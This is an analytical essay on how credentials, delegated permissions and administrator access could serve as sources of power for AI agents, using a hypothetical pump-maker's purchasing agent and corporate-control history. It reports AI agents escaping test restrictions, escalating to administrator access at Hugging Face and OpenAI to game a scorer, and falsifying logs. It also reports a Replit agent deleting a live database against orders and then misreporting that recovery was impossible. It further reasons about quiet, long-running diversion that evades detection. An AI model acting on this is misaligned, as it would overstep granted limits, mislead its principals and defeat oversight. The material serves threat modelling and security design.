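# Credentials, delegated authority and institutional permissions as sources of AI power

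## What authority is and the forms in which an AI system can hold it

Authority is the ability to have instructions carried out because a computer system, an institution or a person accepts one's right to give them. A payroll clerk, for example, may move several million dollars a month without owning any of it. The clerk has leverage, which is the ratio of the value of the resources a person can direct to the value of those they own. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools and accounts, have begun to hold this kind of everyday authority. Companies give them logins to mailboxes, databases and code, and their instructions then work much as an employee's would.

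An advanced AI system that sought power could try to get computing power, money or machines of its own. It could also seek authority, meaning the permissions, keys and positions that would let it control other people's computers, money and machines. Would authority serve it better than having its own resources?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined power as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Later writers on AI takeover have followed this definition. Bales adopts it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and gives the example of money, which is useful for almost any goal, along with land, factories and computing technology. An administrator's password also fits the definition, because whoever holds it can do nearly anything that the computers it unlocks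 can do.

Carlsmith's wording, as quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), also includes the qualifier "in a given environment". This qualifier matters a good deal for authority, because a password works only on one company's systems, and only while they accept it, whereas dollars can be spent nearly everywhere.

Philosophers distinguish the power to do things from power over people. Bales reads Carlsmith's definition as power to do things, but adds that the two can overlap, since controlling other people's labour makes it easier to achieve one's own ends. Much authority combines both kinds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that few versions of the argument about power-seeking AI discuss power in detail. If power is just the ability to achieve a range of goals, an agent could seek it selflessly, to benefit humanity. An agent that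 collects permissions may simply be trying to do its job, and whether such permissions could ever add up to an AI takeover is a separate and harder question.

### Why instructions work

An instruction can succeed on three grounds. A computer may accept a credential (a password, key, token or certificate) as proof of identity or permission. An institution may apply a rule. For example, if company policy lets department heads approve spending up to a limit, the accounts office pays what they approve. Or a person may accept a claim, as when a receptionist believes a caller who says she is from head office.

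Software applies the same check every time, so it accepts an unusual request with a valid token unless someone has written a rule against that kind of request. A person can notice that a request is unusual, though people often don't stop to look. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that AI agents also have such a zone, bounded by safety training and system instructions, and that in a long chain of agents, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding pass from one agent to many others.

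A computer system checks authority in two parts. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. The fullest account of how this works for agents is *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. It describes authorization as deciding whether a particular agent may take a particular action for a particular party at that moment, a decision any service has to make. When an agent works for a user, the service must authenticate both, the agent as software it trusts and the user as a person who really meant to delegate. The paper also recommends using a gateway to intercept each request and a separate service to hold the policy and return "permit" or "deny", so that security staff can change the rules in one place.

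In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent may be able to call a tool without having the right to use it, and that access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone. They also distinguish a grant from an approval. In a grant, a user delegates part of her own authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is someone's explicit consent to one sensitive operation or to a wider grant.

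### Five kinds of authority in one purchasing agent

A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial pumps has 400 employees and spends about $40 million a year on castings, bearings and motors. It puts an AI agent in charge of keeping the factory supplied with parts. The agent watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and handles invoices. It owns nothing, so everything it can do comes from authority, and the company could give it five kinds.

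The IT department might make the agent an administrator of the purchasing software so that it can add new suppliers on its own. Administrator access also lets the agent change the authority that users of the software hold, because it can create accounts, raise spending limits and change who must approve an order.

The agent may need to sign messages digitally. A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a message came from the private key's holder and that nobody altered it. If the agent holds the company's signing key, a supplier's software will treat every order the agent signs as the company's own. The agent's authority then extends outside the firm to anyone who trusts the key.

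Approval is a separate form of authority, in which the agent agrees to something another person proposed. For example, a maintenance supervisor asks for $3,000 worth of seals and the agent agrees. Company policy gives that agreement its effect. Nothing physical happens at that moment, but the seals would not have come without the agent's approval.

A company might also authorise the agent to make payments, such as transfers for invoices of up to $10,000, which the bank will honour because the company has instructed it to. Money sent this way is often hard to recover. Tomašev and colleagues class making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider as irreversible, and they want stricter safeguards on such tasks than on reversible ones like drafting an email.

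Finally, the agent can tell people what to do. It might tell the warehouse to hold a lorry until noon, or ask a supplier to switch to another alloy. The only credential check behind such a message may be the one that let the agent into its mailbox. The warehouse manager holds the lorry because messages from purchasing have always been worth acting on.

A company might consider each of these separately and find each one reasonable. Microsoft warns about this in its guidance for organizations that deploy agents. If a company connects one agent to its mail, documents, support tickets and source code, each connection may seem safe when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent combine information from all four and do things that nobody approved in combination. The pump maker has the same problem if its agent can add a supplier, approve an order from that supplier and pay the invoice, because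 the agent could then complete a purchase without any employee being involved.

### Whose name is on the order

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the agent to buy 200 bearings. The order could appear in the ordering system as coming from the agent under its own account, from the agent acting for the manager, or from the manager herself, as though she had typed it in.

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes the last two cases. It is an internet standard for exchanging one security token for another. A token is a piece of data that software presents to show who it is or what it may do. In impersonation, one party receives another's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable" from that other party there. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it represents someone else. A delegation token can name both the manager, as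 the subject, and the agent, as the actor. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the token can record that step too. Neither term applies when a party acts directly on its own behalf.

Jones and colleagues note that an issuer can restrict impersonation in scope or time, or even to a single use. But impersonation can leave no record that the agent acted. South reports that services often log an agent's request in exactly the same way as an action by the user. If the agent orders 20,000 bearings instead of 200, the order may be logged as the manager's.

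South's account of current practice centres on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. MCP's first design had no authentication, but its developers have since settled on OAuth 2.1, a version of the framework behind the familiar screen where users decide whether an app may see their calendar. The user logs in, reviews the access the agent is requesting and consents. An authorization server then issues a token with limited scope, which the agent presents to the service.

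According to South, this works well inside a single organization while the user is present, but less well when an agent crosses from one company's systems to another's or keeps working for days after the user has left. No popular protocol covers a single agent shared by a team of people with different permissions. Another gap is that after an agent logs in to an MCP server, the server still has to log in to the final service, such as Salesforce, and often does so with custom code.

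Some agents operate a web browser as a person would, reading the screen and clicking, instead of using delegation tokens. South describes these agents as effectively impersonating users, because they bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces, and a website can hardly tell the agent's clicks from the user's. The pump maker would soon run into this with its smaller suppliers. The larger ones might accept delegation tokens, but a small foundry whose web shop only takes a password has no way to record that the agent is acting for the manager, so the agent logs in as the manager.

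*Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, describes people giving agents their personal and workplace credentials as a practice that has quickly become common. It adds that many agents run on an employee's own machine under the employee's account, which lets them impersonate the employee with broad access. The post draws on public comments and talks with industry but gives no count, so the share of agents that work this way is unclear.

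Microsoft finds that teams "consistently fail" to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a delegated user's scope or some mix, and the answer determines who is accountable when something goes wrong. NIST has not settled the question either. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegation in "on behalf of" cases. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, the project is still collecting comments and a draft project description is still to come.

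The identity an AI system used would matter in practice if it wanted power. An agent acting under its own name has the rights someone chose to give it, while one using a manager's password has all of her access, including access she forgot about years ago. The company also cannot lock the agent out by cancelling that password without locking her out too.

### Granted, stolen and claimed authority

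Authority also differs by how the holder got it. The pump maker's agent has granted authority when its principal, the company it acts for, gave it the permission. This authority ends when the principal withdraws it or a time limit runs out. While it lasts, the more likely problem is that it covers more than anyone intended. According to Zhou and Zhang, this happens because the user names a goal and the agent works out the steps as it goes, so nobody can list the necessary permissions at the start. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use tools or data in ways nobody expected, and may delete entire datasets. An access check won't prevent the deletion if the agent has permission to delete the data.

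Authority can be stolen because many credentials prove only that someone holds them. NIST notes that static keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity" and work for any person or program that obtains one. Jones and colleagues add that if a token-exchange service does not authenticate the software that calls it, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for others. The thief loses this authority when the credential expires or the owner notices and cancels it. Some newer tokens are of little use to a thief because the service also requires proof that the sender holds a particular cryptographic key.

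An agent could cross the line between granted and stolen authority by itself. NIST cautions that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may come across orphaned credentials, which are logins that nobody manages any more, and use them to gain further privileges. Suppose the purchasing agent, on an ordinary search through old configuration files, finds a key to the bank's payment interface that a former IT manager left there. Nobody gave the agent that key, but the bank's software cannot detect this and will accept the payment if the key is still valid.

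An agent relies on claimed authority when it says it has approval but has no credential to show for it. For example, it might tell a supplier that the finance director has approved a large order when she has not. A system that requires a credential would reject the claim, but a salesperson who wants the order may well accept it. A phone call to the finance director would reveal that the claim is false. If nobody calls her, the company may still have to honour the order, because under the doctrine of apparent authority the law sometimes holds a firm to what its own conduct led an outsider to believe.

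Agents also receive such claims. Zhou and Zhang argue that a document an agent retrieves may inform its decisions without giving it permission to do anything. The difficulty, they argue, is keeping text from gaining authority merely because it has entered the agent's context, the material the model works from. If a supplier's quote says that orders above $50,000 no longer need approval, the purchasing agent should use the prices in the quote but still follow the company's approval rule.

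## Why control over other people's resources can be worth more than owning some

The pump maker's purchasing agent directs about $40 million of spending a year and owns none of it. Its leverage, the ratio of what it controls to what it owns, therefore has no finite value. People who control other people's property usually own at least a little of it, so their leverage is finite. Some American financiers of the 1920s and 1930s controlled property worth more than a hundred times the money they put in, and for one of them the figure was more than ten thousand times.

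### Owners without control

The classic account of such leverage is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. Much of its evidence comes from an earlier article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). Means divided ownership into interests and powers. An owner has interests in a business, meaning grounds to expect that others will run it for the owner's benefit, and usually has powers over it too. When a child inherits a company, the child has the interests while a guardian has the powers. Means called whoever held the major powers "the control", and in most cases he looked for the people who could choose a majority of the board of directors.

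In some of the largest companies, the people in control owned almost nothing. The biggest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its stock at the end of 1929, and the twenty biggest together held 2.7%. No director held as much as 0.1%. The managers kept control through the annual election. A shareholder could stay away, cast a vote too small to matter, or sign the vote over to a proxy committee that the management had picked. The committee then elected the directors, so the managers could in effect name their own successors.

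Means classified the 200 largest American companies by who controlled them. Together these companies held nearly half of all corporate wealth outside finance. Managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Owners of half or more of the stock controlled only 11%, which held 6% of the wealth. Means admitted that many of these classifications were careful guesses.

The pattern was less general than Means's readers assumed. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer traced the ultimate owners of large firms in 27 wealthy economies. They found that most firms had a controlling owner, typically a family or the state, except where the law protected shareholders very well. But these owners, too, had power well beyond their share of the profits, mainly through taking part in management and controlling firms through pyramids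 of companies.

### A pyramid with three levels

Suppose a factory company has shares worth $100 million. A holding company owns 51% of them and nothing else, so it is worth $51 million. A second holding company owns 51% of the first, a stake worth about $26 million, and a founder owns 51% of the second, which costs her about $13.3 million. She chooses the second holding company's board, which votes its shares to choose the first holding company's board, which chooses the factory company's board the same way. She therefore controls the factory company with 13.3% of its capital, a leverage of about 7.5. Outside shareholders at the three levels have put in the other $86.7 million.

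In a pyramid of companies, the controller's share of the rights to the bottom firm's cash is the product of the stakes at each level. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, give the boundary case of 50% at each level, where three levels leave the controller with 12.5%. They show that with enough levels the share can be as small as the controller likes. As long as she keeps half the votes at every level, nobody can dislodge her by buying shares.

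The Van Sweringen brothers built a real pyramid of this kind. By the start of 1930, according to Means, they controlled eight major railroads with assets of over $2 billion through an investment of less than $20 million. Their investment made up 51% of the capital in the top company, 8% in the Alleghany Corporation below it, and 0.25% in a small railway near the bottom. At some levels they held only a large minority of the votes, which can be enough for control when the other shareholders are scattered.

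Control of the system was later sold for much less. The New Republic's *Railroad King New Style* describes how Robert Young, a stockbroker, contributed $255,000 to the purchase of the controlling stock when the railroads were worth about $3 billion, or $85 for each million dollars of railroad. A partner paid most of the purchase price, so the figure makes Young's bargain look somewhat better than it was, but Young kept control.

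A small stake also changes which projects a controller prefers. Bebchuk and colleagues compare two projects, one of which brings the controller a private benefit. If that benefit is $3 million, perhaps from a contract with a relative's firm, a controller with half the shares will turn down the other project unless it is worth at least $3 million more in total. With a tenth of the shares, she will turn it down unless it is worth at least $27 million more, because nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people. For the founder with 13.3%, the figure is nearly $20 million.

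An AI agent owns no shares in the company it works for, so it bears none of the loss if it misuses the company's resources. Salaried employees are in much the same position, which is one reason companies audit them. Whether an agent has anything like a private benefit to pursue depends on its goals, but if it does, it has no ownership stake to deter it.

### What authority yields before it stops working

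The return on authority depends on how long it lasts as well as on how much it covers. No published model supplies the following formula. It is a rough illustration, and its inputs are invented:

value obtained = r × a × T × (1 − c)

Here r is the value of the instructions given per hour, a is the share of those instructions that computers, banks or people accept, T is the number of hours until the authority stops working, and c is the share of the value that the owner later recovers. Any spending limit or account balance caps the result.

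Suppose one agent openly abuses its authority to make payments. Half the payments it orders fail, and the company cuts it off after fifteen minutes. A second agent diverts much smaller sums through payments that look routine, and goes unnoticed for 2,000 hours. That is about a working year for an office employee, or twelve weeks for software that runs day and night.

| | Open abuse | Unnoticed diversion |
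|---|---|---|
| Value instructed per hour (r) | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Share accepted (a) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Hours until authority stops (T) | 0.25 | 2,000 |
| Share recovered (c) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value obtained | $150,000 | about $35.6 million |

The second agent instructs a hundredth as much per hour as the first but ends up with nearly 240 times as much. Most of the difference comes from time, since the second agent has 2,000 hours, 8,000 times as long as the first agent's fifteen minutes. To match the second agent in fifteen minutes, the first would have had to issue instructions worth about $475 million an hour. Some institutions do move such sums, and an agent with access to one may gain more by acting quickly than by waiting, as the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank in 2016 evidently thought.

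Doubling acceptance would double the result if T stayed the same, but it also lengthens T, because refusals attract attention. Suppose the second agent sends one $20,000 instruction an hour, and one refusal in twenty leads somebody to investigate and shut the agent out. With 99% acceptance, it meets a refusal every 100 hours on average and lasts about 2,000 hours. With 50% acceptance, it would last about 40 hours, and its takings would fall to $360,000. An agent would therefore probably last longer by asking only for things that people and systems were already used to granting.

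Evidence from human fraud supports the same point about time, though the sums are much smaller. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people who misused their jobs for gain. The median fraud by an ordinary employee cost $50,000 and lasted 8 months, or about $6,300 a month. For owners and executives, the figures were $475,000 and 23 months, or about $20,700 a month. So the people with more authority took money about three times as fast and for nearly three times as long.

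Across all ranks, frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that ran for more than five years. These are correlations. The study can also only include frauds that were discovered, and others may have lasted even longer.

The average loss in the study was about $1.5 million, so $35.6 million is an extreme case. The pump maker could not lose that much this way. At $20,000 an hour for 2,000 hours, the agent would divert $40 million, which is all the company spends on parts in a year, and the factory would run out of bearings long before then. If the company would notice any loss above 1% of its spending, the agent could divert at most $400,000 a year without being noticed. To divert as much as the table shows, it would need access to a company that spent about $4 billion a year.

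### What the holder doesn't have to pay for

A factory's owner has to buy it, keep it running, find people who know how to work it and deal with anyone who objects to their owning it. Someone who has authority over the factory without owning it leaves most of this to the owner.

The most obvious advantage of controlling resources without owning them is avoiding the purchase price. Means thought it practically impossible for any outsider to finance buying a majority of General Motors, while the managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad ran a company of comparable standing with well under 1% of its stock. People who control a firm can also use its money to extend their control. Almeida and Wolfenzon point out in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups* that a family that controls one firm can use all of that firm's retained earnings to set up another, including the part that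 belongs to other shareholders.

An agent that controls resources without owning them also avoids paying for their upkeep. The pump maker pays for its own electricity, repairs and insurance no matter who gives the orders, and it probably pays for the computing that the agent runs on. Means noticed that the people in control of a corporation can even charge it for their fight to stay in power, while their challengers have to raise their own money.

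Control over an organisation with trained staff may save an AI system more than it would save a human financier. The Van Sweringens' railroads came with crews, repair shops and timetables, but a human buyer could have hired replacements. Software cannot load a lorry, so an AI system that owned an empty factory would still need people or robots to do the work. The purchasing agent can send a message to warehouse staff who already know their jobs.

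Buying things openly also invites resistance. The New Republic reports that General Motors executives planned to join Young in his railroad purchase but dropped out when a senator made clear there would be a full investigation. Using existing authority usually attracts less notice, because most such use is routine.

### Limited, logged and removable

One objection is that delegated authority is weak, because the owner can limit what an agent may do, record what it does, and revoke the authority at any time.

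A $10,000 ceiling on each payment holds however capable the agent is, provided the agent can't change the ceiling, but it does little to limit a long run of smaller payments. Authority is also harder to convert than money, since an agent with permission to order castings can't use it to rent computing power unless someone else cooperates.

Logging is less reassuring, at least judging by human fraud. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds, with more than half of those tips coming from employees, while automated transaction monitoring caught only a few per cent. The typical fraud lasted a year even though these organizations kept accounts, and in 19% of cases the fraudster had entered false transactions into the accounting system. But the frauds that automated monitoring caught had a median duration of 7 months, so it seems to help when set up properly.

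AI agents could be easier or harder to catch than people. Software can record every action an agent takes, and a second program can read the entire log, which no auditor has time to do. But the most common warning sign in ACFE's cases, present in 39% of them, was that the fraudster was living beyond their means. Colleagues can notice a new car, but an agent shows no such signs, and if it has replaced most of a department, fewer people are left to notice anything wrong.

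Removing someone from control can be harder than the formal rules suggest. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had been in substantial control of Standard Oil of Indiana for years, with 14.5% of its voting stock, when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and would not let Rockefeller use the company's system for collecting proxies. As Means tells it, Rockefeller had to hire eminent lawyers and write to the shareholders at considerable expense before he won with 59% of all the votes. Time limits can also fail. At the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, trustees held the shareholders' votes for five years and could renew that term five times without asking anyone, for a total of thirty years.

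An ordinary AI agent has no such defences. The pump maker's IT department can simply cancel its account, and one can measure how quickly companies do this in practice. But cancelling access fast helps much more against open abuse than against quiet diversion. If the company in the first case had cut the agent off in five minutes instead of fifteen, it would have lost $50,000 instead of $150,000. In the second case, nearly all of the 2,000 hours passed before anyone knew of a problem, so acting ten minutes sooner would have made almost no difference. The objection is right that the owner can take authority back, but an owner who doesn't know about the diversion has no reason to do so.

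### When it is better to own

Owning resources is better than controlling someone else's when an agent needs them for a long time and other people would object to the use. Suppose an agent secretly uses 1% of a company's $10 million computing cluster. It has the use of $100,000 worth of machines, and the company pays for the electricity. If the machines last five years and the company discovers and stops this after three months, the agent has had only about $5,000 worth of use. An agent that needed computing for the full five years would do better with its own machines, if it could afford them and had somewhere to put them.

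An owner can sell an asset, borrow against it or leave it idle for years, none of which an employee can do with a spending limit. This advantage may be smaller for an AI system, because courts do not generally treat software as able to own property. An AI system's "own" money would probably sit in an account in the name of a person or a company, and the system's access to it would depend on what that person or company allowed.

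Ownership and control can also support each other. Rockefeller won his fight partly because he owned a sizable share of the company and partly because of his wealth and standing. Means wondered whether Rockefeller could have kept control with a noticeably smaller stake, or whether a less prominent man could have kept it with 15%.

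## Administrator access

Means identified the people in control of a corporation by asking who could choose its board. The nearest equivalent in a computer system is the administrator, who decides what every other user may do. At the pump maker, an ordinary user of the purchasing software can place an order or look up a delivery. An administrator can change spending limits and approval rules, and can read everything in the system, including other people's orders and any passwords the software keeps for its own use. She can create accounts, even for people who don't exist, and grant permissions to any account, including her own. She can usually also alter or delete the logs on the machines she runs, including the records of her own actions.

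An administrator's power depends on what she administers. The administrator of a single machine, often called "root", controls only that machine. Companies often group machines into clusters, which a program such as Kubernetes manages as a unit. A cluster administrator controls every program running in the cluster. The administrator of the company's cloud account can create and delete whole clusters.

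### The right to grant permissions

The right to grant permissions is more powerful than any other single permission because its holder can obtain the others and restore them when someone takes them away. Suppose the IT department decides that the purchasing agent should no longer approve invoices. Removing that permission is enough if the agent is an ordinary user, but an agent that can grant permissions can give it back to itself or to another account it creates. An auditor who lists the agent's current permissions will therefore miss those it could still grant itself.

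Some software limits which permissions a user can grant. Kubernetes, for example, does not by default let users grant permissions they lack. But a full administrator already has every permission, so the rule only restricts users with fewer permissions.

An administrator may also be able to reach systems where she has no account. Business software often stores credentials for the other programs it works with, and someone who can read everything can read those too. At the pump maker, the route from the purchasing software to the company's money might look like this:

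```
administrator of the purchasing software
  → reads the stored login for the accounting system
    → reads the accounting system's stored key for the bank
      → sends payments, up to the key's limit
```

The route works only if each stored login has permission to read the next credential. If the purchasing software's login can only submit invoices to the accounting system, the route ends there. Security teams draw such routes as a graph, with an arrow wherever one account can read another's credential, reset its password or change its permissions. An account can potentially control everything the arrows lead to, but a list of its permissions may show only the start of the route.

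### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran it with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the open internet, but they got around both restrictions.

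The agents began at Hugging Face with the permissions of ordinary users. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, confirmed that they gave both read and write access, and shared them with other agents. The next day, agents began running commands on a worker, one of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. Within 13 hours of reaching that first worker, they had administrative access across several clusters. They eventually ran commands on 41 workers, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

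Stored credentials helped the agents spread. Through one worker's account, an agent could read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters and use it to list about 54 destinations. OpenAI describes the agent's access at that point as equivalent to an administrator's, but read-only and limited to one cluster. Other agents later created their own programs in two more clusters, which showed that they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as read them.

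Hugging Face later published a timeline of the attack. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. This total includes preparation on other companies' systems, and it is a minimum because it covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The Hacker News, reporting on the same timeline, says the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

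The agents also used credentials they found exposed on the internet to open four accounts on four other services. According to an update from OpenAI (2026), the agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

Many agents can use the same credential. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation group METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent found a production credential on the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agents had built the board using only the permission OpenAI gave them to install software packages.

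They also made themselves administrators at OpenAI. From 26 June to 4 July, agents held administrator access to the service that supplied those packages, and one created a lasting account there. OpenAI revoked their credentials on 5 July. Agents later regained administrator access, partly with forged identity tokens. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

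The two companies at first believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions in about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. These agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer, but thought the scorer would reject it if it detected their method. METR's account is probably the better one, since Hugging Face could only infer motives from actions. However, METR left much of the reading to AI tools that it calls "often-unreliable".

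Either way, the agents were trying to game a test by taking control of another company's servers, and METR found that they knew the attack was outside their task. This is fairly direct evidence for the argument that AI systems may seek power as a means to quite narrow goals, in this case a passing score.

The narrow goal may also explain why the damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets connected with tests of this kind. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. An intruder with similar access and a different aim might have caused far more harm.

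### Credentials collected in bulk

Google's threat intelligence group published findings in September 2026 on criminals who use AI agents to collect credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one attacker, apparently after money, who took over part of an organization's cloud infrastructure and ran a group of AI agents from it. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that compromised thousands of other parties' credentials. Google also found a server holding more than 23,800 harvested secrets, with a dashboard for checking and managing them.

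Most of these credentials may have opened only one account each, and some may no longer have worked. But a collector who tests thousands of them doesn't need to know in advance which belong to administrators.

A credential can be valuable even without administrator access. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how someone stole METR's key to a paid AI model and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model credits were worth about $600,000. With administrator access to the same account, the thief might also have been able to raise spending limits or create more keys, and so continue after METR cancelled the stolen one.

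Criminals have also used stolen access to obtain computing power. In an April 2026 case described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, an attacker used hijacked cloud accounts to start machines with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and left the victim with the bill. An AI system could in principle obtain computing power the same way, at least until someone noticed the cost.

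People still directed these campaigns. Google said in September that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Hugging Face had described the July intrusion as autonomous from start to finish. The two statements are compatible because Google was writing about criminals and state-backed groups, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

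### Damage with legitimate access

An agent can also do serious damage with access that its principal gave it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin said publicly that the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

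The agent used its own permission to change the live database, not a stolen credential. Lemkin had ordered it in conversation to stop, but no permission rule enforced the order, so the database software carried out the deletion like any other valid command. Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes on a test copy would not affect the real data.

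The Replit case involved much less access than the intrusion at Hugging Face but did more immediate damage to data. OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions and, as far as Hugging Face could find, left its public models and datasets unaltered. Replit's agent destroyed a live database without having to break into anything. This kind of accident is also harder to set an alarm for, because the agent uses its own account to do something the account is allowed to do.

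### Authority and hacking skill

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that OpenAI's agents got so far mainly because Hugging Face's systems accepted the credentials they found, and less because the agents were good at hacking. Once the agents could run commands inside Hugging Face, it says, exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting".

The order of events only partly supports this. On 10 July the agents already had working user credentials, but these did not make them administrators. They had to exploit previously unknown software weaknesses before they could run commands on Hugging Face's workers. They then used credentials stored on those workers to enter clusters, code repositories and the company's messaging platform. Some of these later steps still took skill, but the agents no longer had to find a new weakness for every system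 they entered.

A narrower credential stopped one of the agents. According to OpenAI, this agent, running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, also took control of a worker and obtained a temporary credential for the underlying machine. The credential let it read information about that machine and one program on it, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. The agents that got furthest ran on a different model, which OpenAI has called more capable, so the narrower credential may not be the only reason this agent got less far. Still, the refusal shows that an attacker can break in and gain little if the account it takes over has few rights.

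Authority is also easier to pass on than skill. An agent that finds a weakness in software has to work out how to exploit it, but it can use a stolen password without that step. A highly skilled AI system with few permissions would have to keep finding new weaknesses, and exploiting any of them might expose it. A much less skilled system could do great harm with an administrator's password, and Replit's agent did its damage with less access than that.

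### What an administrator cannot do

An administrator has special rights only within the system she administers. OpenAI's agents gained full control of a container (an isolated software environment) that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. They could run anything inside it and used it as a base for the attack, but Modal reported that its own platform remained secure.

Control of a system also cannot provide information that the system does not hold. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face slowed partly because it had produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer, although many of the agents had also stopped running by then. The agents had acted as if their methods might be checked, but as METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never examined how an agent had obtained its answer.

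An administrator can't tamper with logs that the company keeps on a system she doesn't run. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents falsified part of the record of their own actions after taking control of the software that carried out their commands. The cases it found were small tests. Agents also tried to remove earlier entries, but some realized that the log files they could edit were only local copies, and METR saw no sign that any agent changed the real record after the fact.

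Data on a disconnected drive can't be deleted over the network. If the pump maker copies its purchasing records to such a drive every week and locks the drive in a safe, an administrator who wipes the live system can destroy at most a week's work. She could do more harm by changing records a little at a time, since the company would then copy the errors onto the drive.

Physical goods are harder to control through software. A warehouse system's administrator can change the pallet destination shown on a driver's screen, but the driver still has to move the pallet. This limit weakens as companies automate, because a machine that takes commands over the network may carry out those sent by whoever administers it. Even then, somebody next to the machine can usually switch it off.

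Some actions also need the agreement of a second person. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft request to add their change to the main code. Nobody merged the request, and the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day, so it is hard to know whether a more persistent attempt would have succeeded.

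A rule that requires two people restrains an administrator only if she can't change the rule or create a fake account for the second person. If the pump maker's purchasing software requires two approvals for orders above $50,000, its administrator can add another approver within minutes. She has much less control over the bank's requirement to phone the finance director before releasing a large payment, because the bank keeps both the rule and the phone number on its own systems.

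## Signing keys and certificate authorities

Unlike an administrator's password, a signing key works on every system whose owner has agreed to accept it, including systems its holder has never logged in to. In 2023, a hacking group used a Microsoft signing key to get into the US commerce secretary's email.

### How a signature works

Suppose the purchasing agent uses the pump maker's private key to sign an order for 200 bearings. Its software computes a fingerprint of the order, a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to get another number, the signature, and sends the order and the signature to the supplier. The supplier's software computes the fingerprint of the order it received, applies the pump maker's public key to the signature, and accepts the order if the results match.

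RSA, a widely used signature method, does this with remainders. In this example, far too small to be secure, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the order's fingerprint is 4.

```
signing:   4^7 = 16,384, which leaves 16 when divided by 33
checking:  16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33
```

The signature is 16, and checking it gives 4, which matches the order's fingerprint, so the supplier accepts the order. If someone changed the order to 20,000 bearings and its fingerprint became 5, the check would still give 4 and the software would reject it. To sign the altered order, a forger would need the private key, 7, which anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can easily work out. Real RSA keys typically use a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split one with ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could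 do it, which is why Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets a goal of moving critical products to quantum-resistant methods by 2029.

A valid signature on a company's order for bearings shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that order, but it doesn't show that the company wanted the bearings or that nobody has copied the key.

### Issuing authority as well as using it

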